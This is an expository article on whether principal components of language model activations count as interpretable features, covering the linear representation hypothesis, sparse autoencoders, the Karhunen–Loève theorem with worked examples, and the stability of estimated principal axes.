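# Principal components of language model activations as interpretable features

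## Activations, directions and what counts as an interpretable feature

Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method dating from 1901, summarises a large set of vectors with a few directions, at right angles to one another, along which the data spread out most. In an early use on neural networks, Jeffrey Elman applied PCA in 1991 to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow how they moved as the network processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers now apply PCA to the much larger sets of vectors that large language models produce. It is an open question whether a direction that PCA finds in a language model is a *feature*, meaning a property of the text, or of the model's own computation, that the model represents.

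### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. For every token the model holds a vector, usually of some thousands of numbers, and each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. With normalisation steps left out, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer $\ell$ as

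$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where the attention part brings in information from other tokens, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that addition, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. The vector at any layer therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have written. Its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*. A million tokens of text give a million activations at each layer, a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions.

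The projection, or score, of an activation measures how far it lies along a direction, and is the dot product of the activation with a unit vector $u$ in that direction. PCA first subtracts the mean of all the activations, so its scores measure deviations from that mean.

A case small enough to check by hand has four tokens and two dimensions. The activations are (7, 4), (6, 5), (4, 1) and (3, 2), and their mean is (5, 3). Subtracting it leaves (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). The variance of a coordinate is the average of its squares, here 2.5 for both. The covariance is the average product of the two coordinates, here 2, and it is positive because they tend to rise and fall together. These numbers fill the covariance matrix

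$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the variance along any unit direction $u$ is $u^\top C u$. Along the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ it comes to 4.5, and along the other diagonal $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ to 0.5. No direction gives more than 4.5, so the first diagonal is the first principal component, PC1, with 90% of the total variance. Suppose one now keeps only the mean and each token's score on PC1. The activation (7, 4) comes back as (6.5, 4.5), and the average squared error over the four tokens is 0.5, exactly the variance along the direction left out.

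### Features as directions

This arithmetic alone does not give a direction meaning. Researchers usually expect directions to have meaning because of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its current form, in which features with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ produce the activation $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the idea with cats. Activations for different cats all score high on directions such as "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", so they lie near one another. Elhage and colleagues add that individual coordinates have no special status in the residual stream, so a feature may lie along any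 direction.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form; several transformers, for instance, represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak form is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a specific model, layer, feature and body of text, and a claim about a principal component needs the same four details. Their best illustration is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time, but readouts of "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The model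 did represent the stones linearly, but in terms the researchers had not tried at first.

In superposition, a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. An active feature slightly changes the scores along its neighbours' directions, but this interference stays low if features are sparse, so that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions, and when the features were sparse enough, their directions formed a pentagon. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Much of the evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which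 can also happen without superposition.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds features under these assumptions. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights in that sum, which pushes most of them to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million directions on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a token, and the reconstructions kept at least 65% of the variance. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note that PCA compresses a vector into fewer numbers, whereas an SAE may use more numbers than the original as long as nearly all are zero. SAE directions are the main alternative to principal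 components, and much of what researchers know about testing directions comes from work on SAEs.

### Three tests of an interpretable feature

People who call a direction an "interpretable feature" may mean any of three things, and each comes with its own test.

The *description test* checks whether a short description predicts a direction's scores. Peng and colleagues outline a procedure in which a language model compares high-scoring texts with low-scoring ones and proposes a concept that the high-scoring texts share. A model then marks texts for that concept, and the agreement between the marks and the actual scores measures the description's quality. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) starts from the description instead. A model that sees only the description writes some texts that should activate the feature and some that should not,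 and the researchers check whether the average activation is higher on the first group.

A direction passes the *one-concept test* if it responds to a single concept and not to a mixture. In the standard illustration, from Elhage and colleagues, "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures of features. The "cat − car" case matters for principal components because their scores run both ways from the mean, so a component could have cats at one end and cars at the other. A fair version of the test should reject that component but accept one that carries a single contrast, such as past against present tense.

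A direction passes the *use test* if the model relies on it, so that changing an activation along the direction changes the model's behaviour predictably. Researchers commonly test this by steering: they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text, and check whether the output shifts towards the concept the direction is supposed to represent.

A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a direction might have high scores on French prose and computer code, and low scores on everything else. The short description "French or code" would predict its scores almost perfectly, but the direction would fail the one-concept test. In *FADE*, a framework for grading descriptions, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) accept such a feature as long as its description names both topics. They also measured purity, which is how exclusively a feature's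 strong activations belong to the described concept. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 10% of features whose descriptions did best on a popular predictive score had lower purity than the whole sample.

A direction could also respond to only one concept even though the concept's name predicts its scores badly. For example, it might respond only to chess, but to just one chess passage in twenty, with no visible pattern. There may also be concepts that people have no words for. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as human-understandable properties. Their example was a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might learn to represent before chemists discover it. Failing a description test is therefore much stronger evidence against an interpretation of a direction than against the direction being a feature.

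A direction can pass the use test and fail the description test. For example, adding it might reliably make the model talk about the weather, while its scores on ordinary text follow no pattern that anyone can name. Some real features come close to this. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave SAE features of Google's Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the tokens that the feature's direction would promote if it were fed straight to the model's output stage. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those promoted tokens, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the promoted tokens' probability. One feature promoted "hair" and had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it steered the model into a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.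 Another feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school".

Arad and colleagues sampled features from every layer and seldom found one with both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. Both scores depend on counts of particular tokens, so an abstract feature in a middle layer could score low on both and still be meaningful.

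In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) compare features without relying on token lists. They asked AI agents to find the best SAE feature for each of 20 concepts and compared the choices with reference features that experts had picked. On separating texts about the concept from similar texts without it, the experts' features scored 98.92 out of 100 and the best agent's scored 92.91. On steering, the scores were 57.75 and 31.47. The two scales measure different things, so the experts' lower score on steering proves little. The gap between agents and experts is more telling, because the best agent's features were almost as good as the experts' at separating texts but much worse at steering.

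Lee and colleagues explain why this can happen. A readout fitted to activations is evidence only that an activation contains some information, which is a claim about the path from the input to the activation. Whether the model uses that information depends on the path from the activation to the output.

Published definitions differ in how many of the tests they require. Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept, which covers the tests of description and one concept but not use. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and be causally relevant to it, and *AdaptiveK* (2025) similarly requires coherent inputs and a comprehensible effect on predicted words. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) set the strictest standard in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where the effect of changing a feature must also agree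 with the interpretation drawn from its inputs. A direction that responds to sarcasm but makes the model write recipes when amplified would fail this last requirement.

### Reading an axis, reading a subspace, or only compressing

Claims about principal components also vary widely in strength. The weakest is that they compress the activations. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about harmful prompts, averaged a model's final-layer activations over each prompt and ran PCA on the result. The first 42 components held 64% of the variance and the first 119 held 95%. The paper used the components to estimate how well any linear method could predict the human ratings. No component has to mean anything for this purpose, or for a scatter plot on PC1 and PC2 that only serves to show clusters.

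A stronger claim is that some information lies within a *principal subspace*, the space spanned by the first $k$ components, regardless of which axes are chosen inside it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a line and a $k$-dimensional subspace are different mathematical objects, and that evidence about one does not by itself carry over to the other. The weekday circle, for example, needs two dimensions. If PC1 and PC2 spanned that plane, the plane would be meaningful even though neither component corresponded to a concept on its own.

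Interpreting a single axis is the most ambitious of these uses. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) recommends PCA partly because it yields "human-auditable axes" that people can inspect, correlate with concepts and track over time. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark of interpretability methods, also treats the components as a way to get a more interpretable space, but says that PCA offers no easy way to tell what each one encodes.

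Yao and colleagues point out that the axis reading also assumes a fixed notion of length, because it ranks directions by variance. Taking the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts does not require this assumption. In the four-token example, changing the units of the first coordinate so that its values are ten times larger rotates PC1 from 45 degrees to within 5 degrees of the first coordinate axis, even though the tokens are the same.

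### The disputed inference

Written out, the argument for treating principal components as features has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No other set of equally many directions reconstructs a model's activations better than the leading principal components do.
2. What reconstructs the activations best is what the model represents.
3. Each principal component is therefore a feature of the model.

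The first premise is a theorem, given that "better" means a smaller mean squared error. In the four-token example, keeping only PC1 leaves an error of 0.5, while keeping only one of the original coordinates leaves 2.5.

The second premise, which Barez and colleagues list as PCA's working assumption, is "Variance aligns with features". It needs empirical testing because language models learn to predict tokens, and that objective doesn't reward a match between how much activations vary along a direction and how much that direction affects the model's predictions. Later layers might ignore a high-variance direction and rely on a low-variance one to predict the next word.

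Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises would support a claim about the principal subspace, but any other set of perpendicular axes spanning that subspace reconstructs the activations equally well, so good reconstruction cannot single out the principal axes as features. Doing so requires evidence from outside the calculation, such as which text produced an activation or which token the model predicted next. The covariance matrix does not record this information, and the three tests use it. Bricken and colleagues make a similar argument for their SAEs, saying that a feature's effect on the output can serve as a check because training never uses it.

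## What the Karhunen–Loève theorem proves

No other $k$ directions reconstruct a set of activations better than its first $k$ principal components. This is a special case of the Karhunen–Loève theorem, which mathematicians proved for random functions, such as the temperature over a randomly chosen day. An activation is just a list of $d$ numbers, and for lists the proof takes about a page of algebra.

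### The theorem for random curves

A stochastic process assigns a random value $X(t)$ to every point $t$ of an interval $[a, b]$, so each draw from it is a whole curve. Write $E$ for the average over draws. The theorem assumes that the process is centred, meaning $E[X(t)] = 0$ at every $t$ (if it is not, one subtracts the average curve first). It also assumes that $E[X(t)^2]$ is finite, and that the covariance function

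$$K(s,t) = E[X(s)\,X(t)]$$

is continuous. For daily temperatures, $K$ is large and positive for nine and ten o'clock, because a day that is unusually warm at nine is usually still warm at ten.

The *covariance operator* $\mathcal{C}$ turns one function into another by averaging it against $K$:

$$(\mathcal{C}u)(s) = \int_a^b K(s,t)\,u(t)\,dt.$$

If $u$ has unit length, meaning $\int u^2 = 1$, then $\int u\,(\mathcal{C}u)$ is the variance of the process along $u$. An eigenfunction of $\mathcal{C}$ is a function that the operator only rescales, so that $\mathcal{C}e_k = \lambda_k e_k$. The eigenfunctions can serve as perpendicular axes of unit length for the space of curves, and their eigenvalues are never negative. With the eigenvalues in decreasing order, the theorem is that

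$$X(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} Z_k\, e_k(t), \qquad Z_k = \int_a^b X(t)\,e_k(t)\,dt,$$

where the coefficients $Z_k$ have mean zero, variance $\lambda_k$ and no correlation with one another. If one stops after $k$ terms, no other orthonormal basis gives a smaller mean squared error, for any $k$.

The $Z_j$ are uncorrelated because $E[Z_j Z_k]$ equals $\int e_j\,(\mathcal{C}e_k) = \lambda_k \int e_j e_k$, which is $\lambda_k$ when $j = k$ and zero otherwise. Alexanderian (2026) shows in *A Primer on the Karhunen-Loève Expansion* that the mean squared error at the point $t$ after $n$ terms is $K(t,t) - \sum_{k \le n} \lambda_k e_k(t)^2$. By Mercer's theorem, this error converges to zero uniformly over the interval.

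Like a Fourier series, the Karhunen–Loève expansion writes a curve as a sum of perpendicular functions, but it derives them from the covariance of the process instead of using the same sines and cosines for all data. The number of functions needed also depends on the process. Alexanderian works through curves on $[0,1]$ with covariance $e^{-|s-t|/\ell}$, where $\ell$ sets how far apart two points can be and still vary together. Although the expansion is optimal in both cases, capturing about 99% of the variance takes 21 terms when $\ell = 1$ and 300 when $\ell = 1/16$.

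### From curves to activations

For an activation vector, $t$ runs over the $d$ coordinates instead of over an interval. The integrals become sums, the covariance operator becomes the covariance matrix $C$, and the eigenfunctions become its eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$. The expansion has only $d$ terms and reconstructs the vector exactly, so convergence is no longer an issue. Alexanderian calls this the discrete Karhunen–Loève expansion and notes that it is the same as PCA. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, similarly describe PCA as constructing new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance.

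For a language model, the random draw is an activation. If every activation in a sample is equally likely to be drawn, the theorem holds exactly for that sample, whatever the model or the text. It also holds for an untrained network fed random tokens, so the theorem alone is not evidence that a trained model has any particular features.

Several people reached these results separately. Pearson (1901), in *On lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points*, looked for the line or plane with the smallest sum of squared perpendicular distances from a set of points. Harold Hotelling developed the method independently in the 1930s and named it, according to LIMSWiki's *Principal component analysis*. For random functions, Giambartolomei, in a dissertation on the theorem, credits the first inquiry to D. D. Kosambi in 1943 and the first proper generalisations to Kari Karhunen (1946 and 1947)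 and Michel Loève (1948). *Karhunen-Loeve expansions of Levy processes* (2016) also lists Kac and Siegert among the independent discoverers. Kosambi is often left out; Ramaswamy (2012), in *Integrating Mathematics and History*, points out that he published in the *Journal of the Indian Mathematical Society* and never followed the paper up in a better-known forum.

### Why the leading eigenvectors give the least error

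Let $Z$ be a centred activation, and take any orthonormal axes $u_1, \dots, u_d$. With scores $\alpha_i = u_i^\top Z$, the activation is the sum of all the terms $\alpha_i u_i$. Suppose one keeps the first $k$ terms and drops the rest. The axes are perpendicular and have length one, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the dropped part is the sum of its squared scores. Averaging over activations gives

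$$E\Big\|Z - \sum_{i \le k} \alpha_i u_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_{i > k} E[\alpha_i^2] = \sum_{i > k} u_i^\top C u_i.$$

The error of keeping $k$ axes is thus the variance along the discarded ones. The variances along all $d$ axes add up to the sum of the diagonal entries of $C$, whichever axes we choose, so the $k$ axes that keep the most variance also give the smallest error.

It remains to find the $k$ axes that keep the most. *Approximations in Bases*, a textbook chapter on signal processing, does this by writing each axis in terms of the eigenvectors. The variance along $u_i$ is then a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with weights $(u_i^\top v_j)^2$, and the variance along all $k$ kept axes is

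$$\sum_{i \le k} u_i^\top C u_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} q_j \lambda_j, \qquad q_j = \sum_{i \le k} (u_i^\top v_j)^2.$$

The number $q_j$ is the squared length of the part of $v_j$ that lies inside the kept subspace. Since $v_j$ has length one, $q_j$ is between 0 and 1. The $q_j$ also add up to $k$, because each kept axis contributes exactly 1. Choosing axes therefore amounts to distributing $k$ units of weight over the eigenvalues, with at most one unit on each. The total is largest with one full unit on each of the $k$ largest eigenvalues, and keeping $v_1, \dots, v_k$ does exactly that. In symbols, the shortfall of any other choice is

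$$\sum_{j \le k} \lambda_j - \sum_{j} q_j \lambda_j = \sum_{j \le k} (1 - q_j)(\lambda_j - \lambda_k) + \sum_{j > k} q_j (\lambda_k - \lambda_j),$$

and no term on the right can be negative. Alexanderian gets the same inequality from a result called the Ky Fan maximum principle, which also holds in infinitely many dimensions and so covers random curves.

Take the covariance matrix

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

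Multiplying the covariance matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$ by $(1, 1)$ gives $(8, 8)$, and multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(2, -2)$. The eigenvectors are therefore the two diagonals, with eigenvalues 8 and 2. The total variance is 10, so PC1 keeps 80% of it and leaves an error of 2. Each original coordinate lies halfway between the eigenvectors, so its variance is the average of the eigenvalues, $(8 + 2)/2 = 5$, or 50% of the total.

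PC1 can also be only slightly better for reconstruction than nearby directions. In this example, PC1 keeps 80% of the variance, and an axis 15 degrees away keeps 76%. If a concept lay along that axis, PC1 would still give the better reconstruction but would be 15 degrees off from the concept.

### The best axes for every $k$ at once

The Karhunen–Loève basis has three equivalent properties. Its scores are uncorrelated. For every $k$, its first $k$ axes hold at least as much variance as the first $k$ axes of any other orthonormal basis, and stopping after $k$ terms leaves the least mean squared error.

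The properties about variance and error are equivalent because the kept and lost variance always add up to the same total. If scores on perpendicular axes are uncorrelated, the axes must be eigenvectors of $C$. The covariance between the scores on $u_i$ and $u_j$ is $u_i^\top C u_j$. If this is zero for every other axis $u_i$, then $C u_j$ has no component along any of them, so it is a multiple of $u_j$, and $u_j$ is an eigenvector. Putting the axes in order of variance then gives a Karhunen–Loève basis. Conversely, *Approximations in Bases* proves that a basis with the least error for every $k$ must be a Karhunen–Loève basis.

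The condition "for every $k$" is needed to distinguish the principal components from other axes that span the same subspace. Add to the example a third coordinate with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the other two, so that the eigenvalues are 8, 2 and 1. Keeping PC1 and PC2 leaves an error of 1, and so does keeping the first two original coordinates, because they span the same plane. The two choices differ only when a single axis is kept, in which case PC1 leaves an error of 3 and either of the first two coordinates leaves 6.

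So minimizing the error at one value of $k$ determines a subspace, while minimizing it at every $k$ determines the individual axes, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal. The stronger requirement makes sense for someone who sends a signal one number at a time and may have to stop at any point. It is less clear why it would matter inside a transformer, where the next layer always receives all $d$ coordinates together.

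### What "best" means in the theorem

Pearson called "best fit" "really arbitrary" and chose squared perpendicular distance as one reasonable definition. For ten points with a correlation of −0.98, his line had a slope of −0.546. Minimising the vertical distances instead gave −0.540, and minimising the horizontal ones gave −0.566. The choice makes little difference when the points lie this close to a line, but the three lines can be far apart when the points are more scattered.

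The error in the theorem is also an average over the data, so it gives little weight to rare events. Suppose activations move by 10 units along one direction, but only on one token in 10,000. The variance along that direction is about 0.01. Along a second direction, every token moves up or down by 1 unit, so the variance is 1, a hundred times as much. PCA would keep the second direction and drop the first, even if the first marked, say, the start of a quotation in Latin.

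The approximation is also linear, meaning that all the reconstructions lie in one flat subspace. Several transformers, for example, place the days of the week on a circle. One number, the angle, is enough to locate a day on the circle, but the points vary equally in every direction of the circle's plane, so the best single axis captures only half of the variance. A method that can fit a curve instead of a straight axis can reconstruct the points exactly from one number. The theorem does not compare PCA with such methods.

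The theorem compares only methods that use the same $k$ axes for every input. If the best 50 axes for a mixture of prose and computer code include 20 that matter only for code, only the other 30 help to approximate a sentence of prose.

### Choosing axes separately for each input

*Approximations in Bases* shows how much this last restriction can worsen an approximation. Suppose each signal has eight positions in a ring, with a $+1$ at a random position, a $-1$ at the next one, and zeros elsewhere. There are eight such signals, all equally likely, and each has a squared length of 2.

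One natural basis for them consists of *spikes*, vectors with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. It is not the Karhunen–Loève basis, because neighbouring positions are correlated: when one holds $+1$, the next holds $-1$. The covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them around the ring, and for any covariance of this kind the eigenvectors are Fourier waves. (This fact also makes some principal components look like waves whatever the data mean.) With $P$ positions, the variance along the wave that completes $m$ cycles around the ring is

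$$\lambda_m = \frac{4}{P}\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi m}{P}\right).$$

For eight positions, the two largest eigenvalues are 0.50 and 0.43, so the best two waves capture 0.93 of the total variance of 2, or 46%. Each spike has a variance of 0.25, so any two spikes fixed in advance capture only 25%. As the theorem guarantees, the spikes capture no more than the waves. They capture less here because most signals are zero at a fixed spike's position, while every wave captures a little of every signal.

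If the two axes can be chosen separately for each signal, two spikes placed where the signal is not zero rebuild it exactly. Choosing them separately does not help in the Fourier basis, because shifting a signal changes the phase of each wave but not its strength, so the two strongest waves are the same for all eight signals.

| Two axes from | Same axes for every signal | Axes chosen for each signal |
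|---|---|---|
| Fourier waves (Karhunen–Loève basis) | 46% | 46% |
| Spikes | 25% | 100% |

The gap widens as the ring gets longer. In a ring of 1,000 positions, capturing 90% of the variance takes about 600 fixed waves, while two well-chosen spikes still leave no error. This comparison slightly favors the spikes because it leaves out their positions, which must also be stored. Each position takes about ten bits, so the two together need far less storage than 600 numbers.

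The spikes also describe better how these signals arose. Every signal is a single up-and-down pair at some location, but someone who ran PCA on the signals would find smooth waves and could easily miss this. The spike basis has the same number of perpendicular vectors, so the problem isn't that the waves are perpendicular or too few.

The theorem guarantees that 300 principal components reconstruct the activations at least as well as any other 300 fixed directions. It doesn't cover sparse codes such as SAEs, which choose a small set of active directions separately for each token. An SAE that reconstructed the activations better than PCA with the same number of active directions would therefore not contradict the theorem.

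Whether a sparse code does better depends on the data. For stationary Gaussian processes, whose covariance depends only on the distance between two points, a Fourier transform followed by coding the coefficients in blocks is optimal for lossy compression, a result that Donoho, Vetterli and colleagues (1998) trace to Claude Shannon in *Data Compression and Harmonic Analysis*. *Approximations in Bases* rebuilds a signal with sudden jumps from *wavelets*, short oscillations that each cover a limited stretch of the signal. Selecting the wavelets with the largest coefficients for that signal made the error 17 times smaller than using a set fixed in advance, because the selected ones cluster around the jumps. Cohen and D'Ales (1997), in *Nonlinear Approximation of Random Functions*, studied this kind of selection in Fourier and wavelet bases, focusing on piecewise stationary processes. If the superposition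 hypothesis is right and language model activations consist of a few active features out of a great many, they are more like the spikes than like Gaussian noise.

### Uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other

Two scores are uncorrelated if the average product of their centred values is zero. In general, this does not make them independent, although Pearson described the principal axes as directions of "independent or uncorrelated variation", as if the two words meant the same. They are equivalent for Gaussian data. Alexanderian notes that the coefficients of a Gaussian process are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others.

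Four equally likely activations at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have uncorrelated coordinates, because each coordinate has mean zero and their product is always zero. The principal components are therefore the coordinate axes, with variances of 2 and 0.5. But the scores are not independent, since whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. If the axes stood for "this text is French" and "this text is code", a reader who took uncorrelated to mean independent would wrongly expect some texts to be both.

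The theorem does not account for such patterns because it uses only the data's covariance. For any covariance matrix, there is a Gaussian distribution that has it. Gaussian signals with the same covariance as the spike pairs are irregular noise with no pairs in them, yet they have the same principal components, eigenvalues and reconstruction errors as the spike signals. Someone who has only the Karhunen–Loève basis and its eigenvalues therefore cannot tell what produced the data.

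The matrix with eigenvalues 8 and 2 also shows that a later computation can depend on the direction PCA drops. If the next step uses only the difference between the two coordinates, PC1 is irrelevant to it, because both coordinates increase equally along PC1 and their difference stays the same. Keeping only PC1 would preserve 80% of the variance but remove all the information the next step uses.

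Alexanderian raises the same problem for engineering models that take a random field, such as the permeability of rock, as input. The usual rule is to keep enough terms to capture a chosen share of the variance, often 95%. But the output often depends on only a few of the input's Karhunen–Loève terms, and Alexanderian considers it far more effective to find those terms by measuring how sensitive the output is to each one.

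## When the principal axes are unique, and how stable they are

Minimising the error at a single $k$ determines only the principal subspace. The principal components minimise the error at every $k$, a stricter condition that nearly always leaves only one choice of axes.

### Signs and ties

If an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix $C$ differs from all the others, its eigenvectors lie on a single line, which contains only two unit vectors, $v$ and $-v$. The axis is therefore unique up to sign. The sign depends on the software's convention, so one analyst may find French text at the high end of PC3 and another at the low end.

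If two eigenvalues are equal, then $C(av_1 + bv_2) = \lambda(av_1 + bv_2)$ for any $a$ and $b$. Every direction in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ is therefore an eigenvector, and only the plane is unique. This happens, for example, when the seven weekdays are spaced evenly on a circle. PCA software would still return two perpendicular axes, but their orientation would depend on rounding errors, and a "Monday to Thursday axis" would explain no more variance than any other line through the centre of the circle in that plane.

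Exact ties hardly ever occur among the nonzero eigenvalues of real data, because a little noise is enough to split them. But when a sample has fewer activations than dimensions, several eigenvalues are zero and therefore tied. For example, a thousand activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions have at most 999 nonzero eigenvalues. At least 3,097 are zero, and the axes that correspond to them are arbitrary.

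### What a linear autoencoder learns

A linear autoencoder shows what happens without the stricter condition. This network learns to copy its input through a narrow layer. A matrix $B$ maps $d$ numbers to $k$ hidden units, and a matrix $A$ maps them back to $d$ numbers. Training minimises the squared error of the copy $ABx$. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that when the eigenvalues are distinct, only one map $AB$ is optimal, the projection onto the first $k$ principal components. They also showed that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, so every local minimum is optimal.

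The optimum fixes the product $AB$ but neither of its factors. For any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $M$,

$$(AM)(M^{-1}B) = AB,$$

so the hidden units can hold any invertible mixture of the principal component scores. In the earlier three-coordinate example, with eigenvalues of 8, 2 and 1, two hidden units could hold the scores on PC1 and PC2. They could equally hold $x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$, from which the decoder recovers $x_2$ by subtraction. Both networks leave an error of 1, but the second network's hidden units don't even read perpendicular directions.

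Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end at an $M$ that looks "random". They thought this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the link to PCA, and why the work in them seemed evenly spread over the hidden units.

*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin et al., 2019) shows that penalising the squared weights of a linear autoencoder reduces the freedom in its solution from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections. The same freedom remains if the decoder has to be the transpose of the encoder, and *σ-PCA* (2023) points out that the network can't find the principal axes unless something breaks this symmetry. Penalising the hidden units by unequal amounts breaks it, according to *PCAE* (2026), and the network then learns the ordered components. Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights that is common in training language models, is usually uniform,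 so by analogy with the linear case it gives little reason to expect that a model's own computation follows the ordered axes.

### Near-ties

An analyst has only a sample of activations, and its covariance matrix $\hat C$ differs from the matrix $C$ for all the text the sample represents. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far this error can turn an axis. In the version that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) give in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, the angle $\theta_j$ between the true and the estimated axis satisfies

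$$\sin\theta_j \le \frac{2\,\|\hat C - C\|}{\min(\lambda_{j-1} - \lambda_j,\; \lambda_j - \lambda_{j+1})}.$$

The numerator is twice the largest error in the variance along any direction, and the denominator is the smaller of the two eigenvalue gaps around component $j$. A small gap therefore makes an axis sensitive to small errors.

For a subspace spanned by several principal components, the only eigenvalue gaps that matter are those between its components and the rest. Suppose the first three eigenvalues are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.50, and the estimated variance along any direction is off by at most 0.01. The bound on the sine of the angle between the estimated and true PC1 is then $2 \times 0.01 / 0.01 = 2$. A sine is never above 1, so the bound does not restrict PC1 at all. For the plane of PC1 and PC2, the relevant gap is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, and the subspace version of the bound keeps the estimated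 plane within about 3.3 degrees of the true one.

Davis–Kahan gives a worst case. Climate scientists, who call the principal components of weather maps *empirical orthogonal functions*, use a rule for the typical error that Gerald North and colleagues published in 1982. With $N$ independent observations, the sampling error of an eigenvalue is about

$$\delta\lambda \approx \lambda\sqrt{2/N}.$$

If the error ranges of neighbouring eigenvalues overlap, the rule treats them as an "effective multiplet", a group whose members the sample cannot separate. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, add a formula for the axes. If $\gamma$ is the ratio of the smaller eigenvalue to the larger, mixing between the two turns each axis by a typical angle of $\sqrt{\gamma/N}/(1-\gamma)$ radians, as long as this angle is small. For eigenvalues of 1.00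 and 0.99, the two formulas give:

| Independent activations | Sampling error of each eigenvalue | Typical error of the axes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.014 | too large for the formula |
| 80,000 | 0.005 | 20° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 6° |
| 33,000,000 | 0.00025 | 1° |

With 10,000 activations, the sampling error exceeds the gap of 0.01, so the sample is almost useless for telling the two axes apart. With a million, the gap is seven times the error. At 80,000, the pair barely passes North's test and the axes are still off by about 20 degrees, so passing the test is only weak evidence that either axis is accurate enough to interpret on its own.

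Such an error can change how an analyst would describe a component. Quadrelli and colleagues plotted the leading component of winter air-pressure patterns at mid-height in the atmosphere, shifted by one standard error in each direction. Over the Atlantic, one version had features stretched from east to west and the other looked like a wave. Gille, in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, advises treating components with nearly equal variance as a coupled pair.

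### Correlated tokens and rare large values

North's rule assumes independent observations. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their activations tend to be similar, and a million tokens hold less information about the covariance than a million independent draws. Climate researchers correct for this with an effective sample size. If the correlation between successive observations is $r$, the correction that Quadrelli and colleagues use is

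$$N^* = N\,\frac{1 - r^2}{1 + r^2}.$$

If $r = 0.9$, a million tokens would be equivalent to about 105,000 independent ones, and the axes in the table would be off by about 18 degrees instead of 6.

This correction applies when correlations shrink by a constant factor at each step, but dependence in language fades more slowly. In TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured correlations between tokens that fall with distance $n$ roughly as $n^{-0.88}$. Going from 10 to 100 tokens apart reduces such a correlation by a factor of less than 8. The measurement is of tokens, not a model's activations, so it does not directly give an effective sample size, but it suggests that a few tokens from each of many documents will determine the axes better than many tokens from a few documents.

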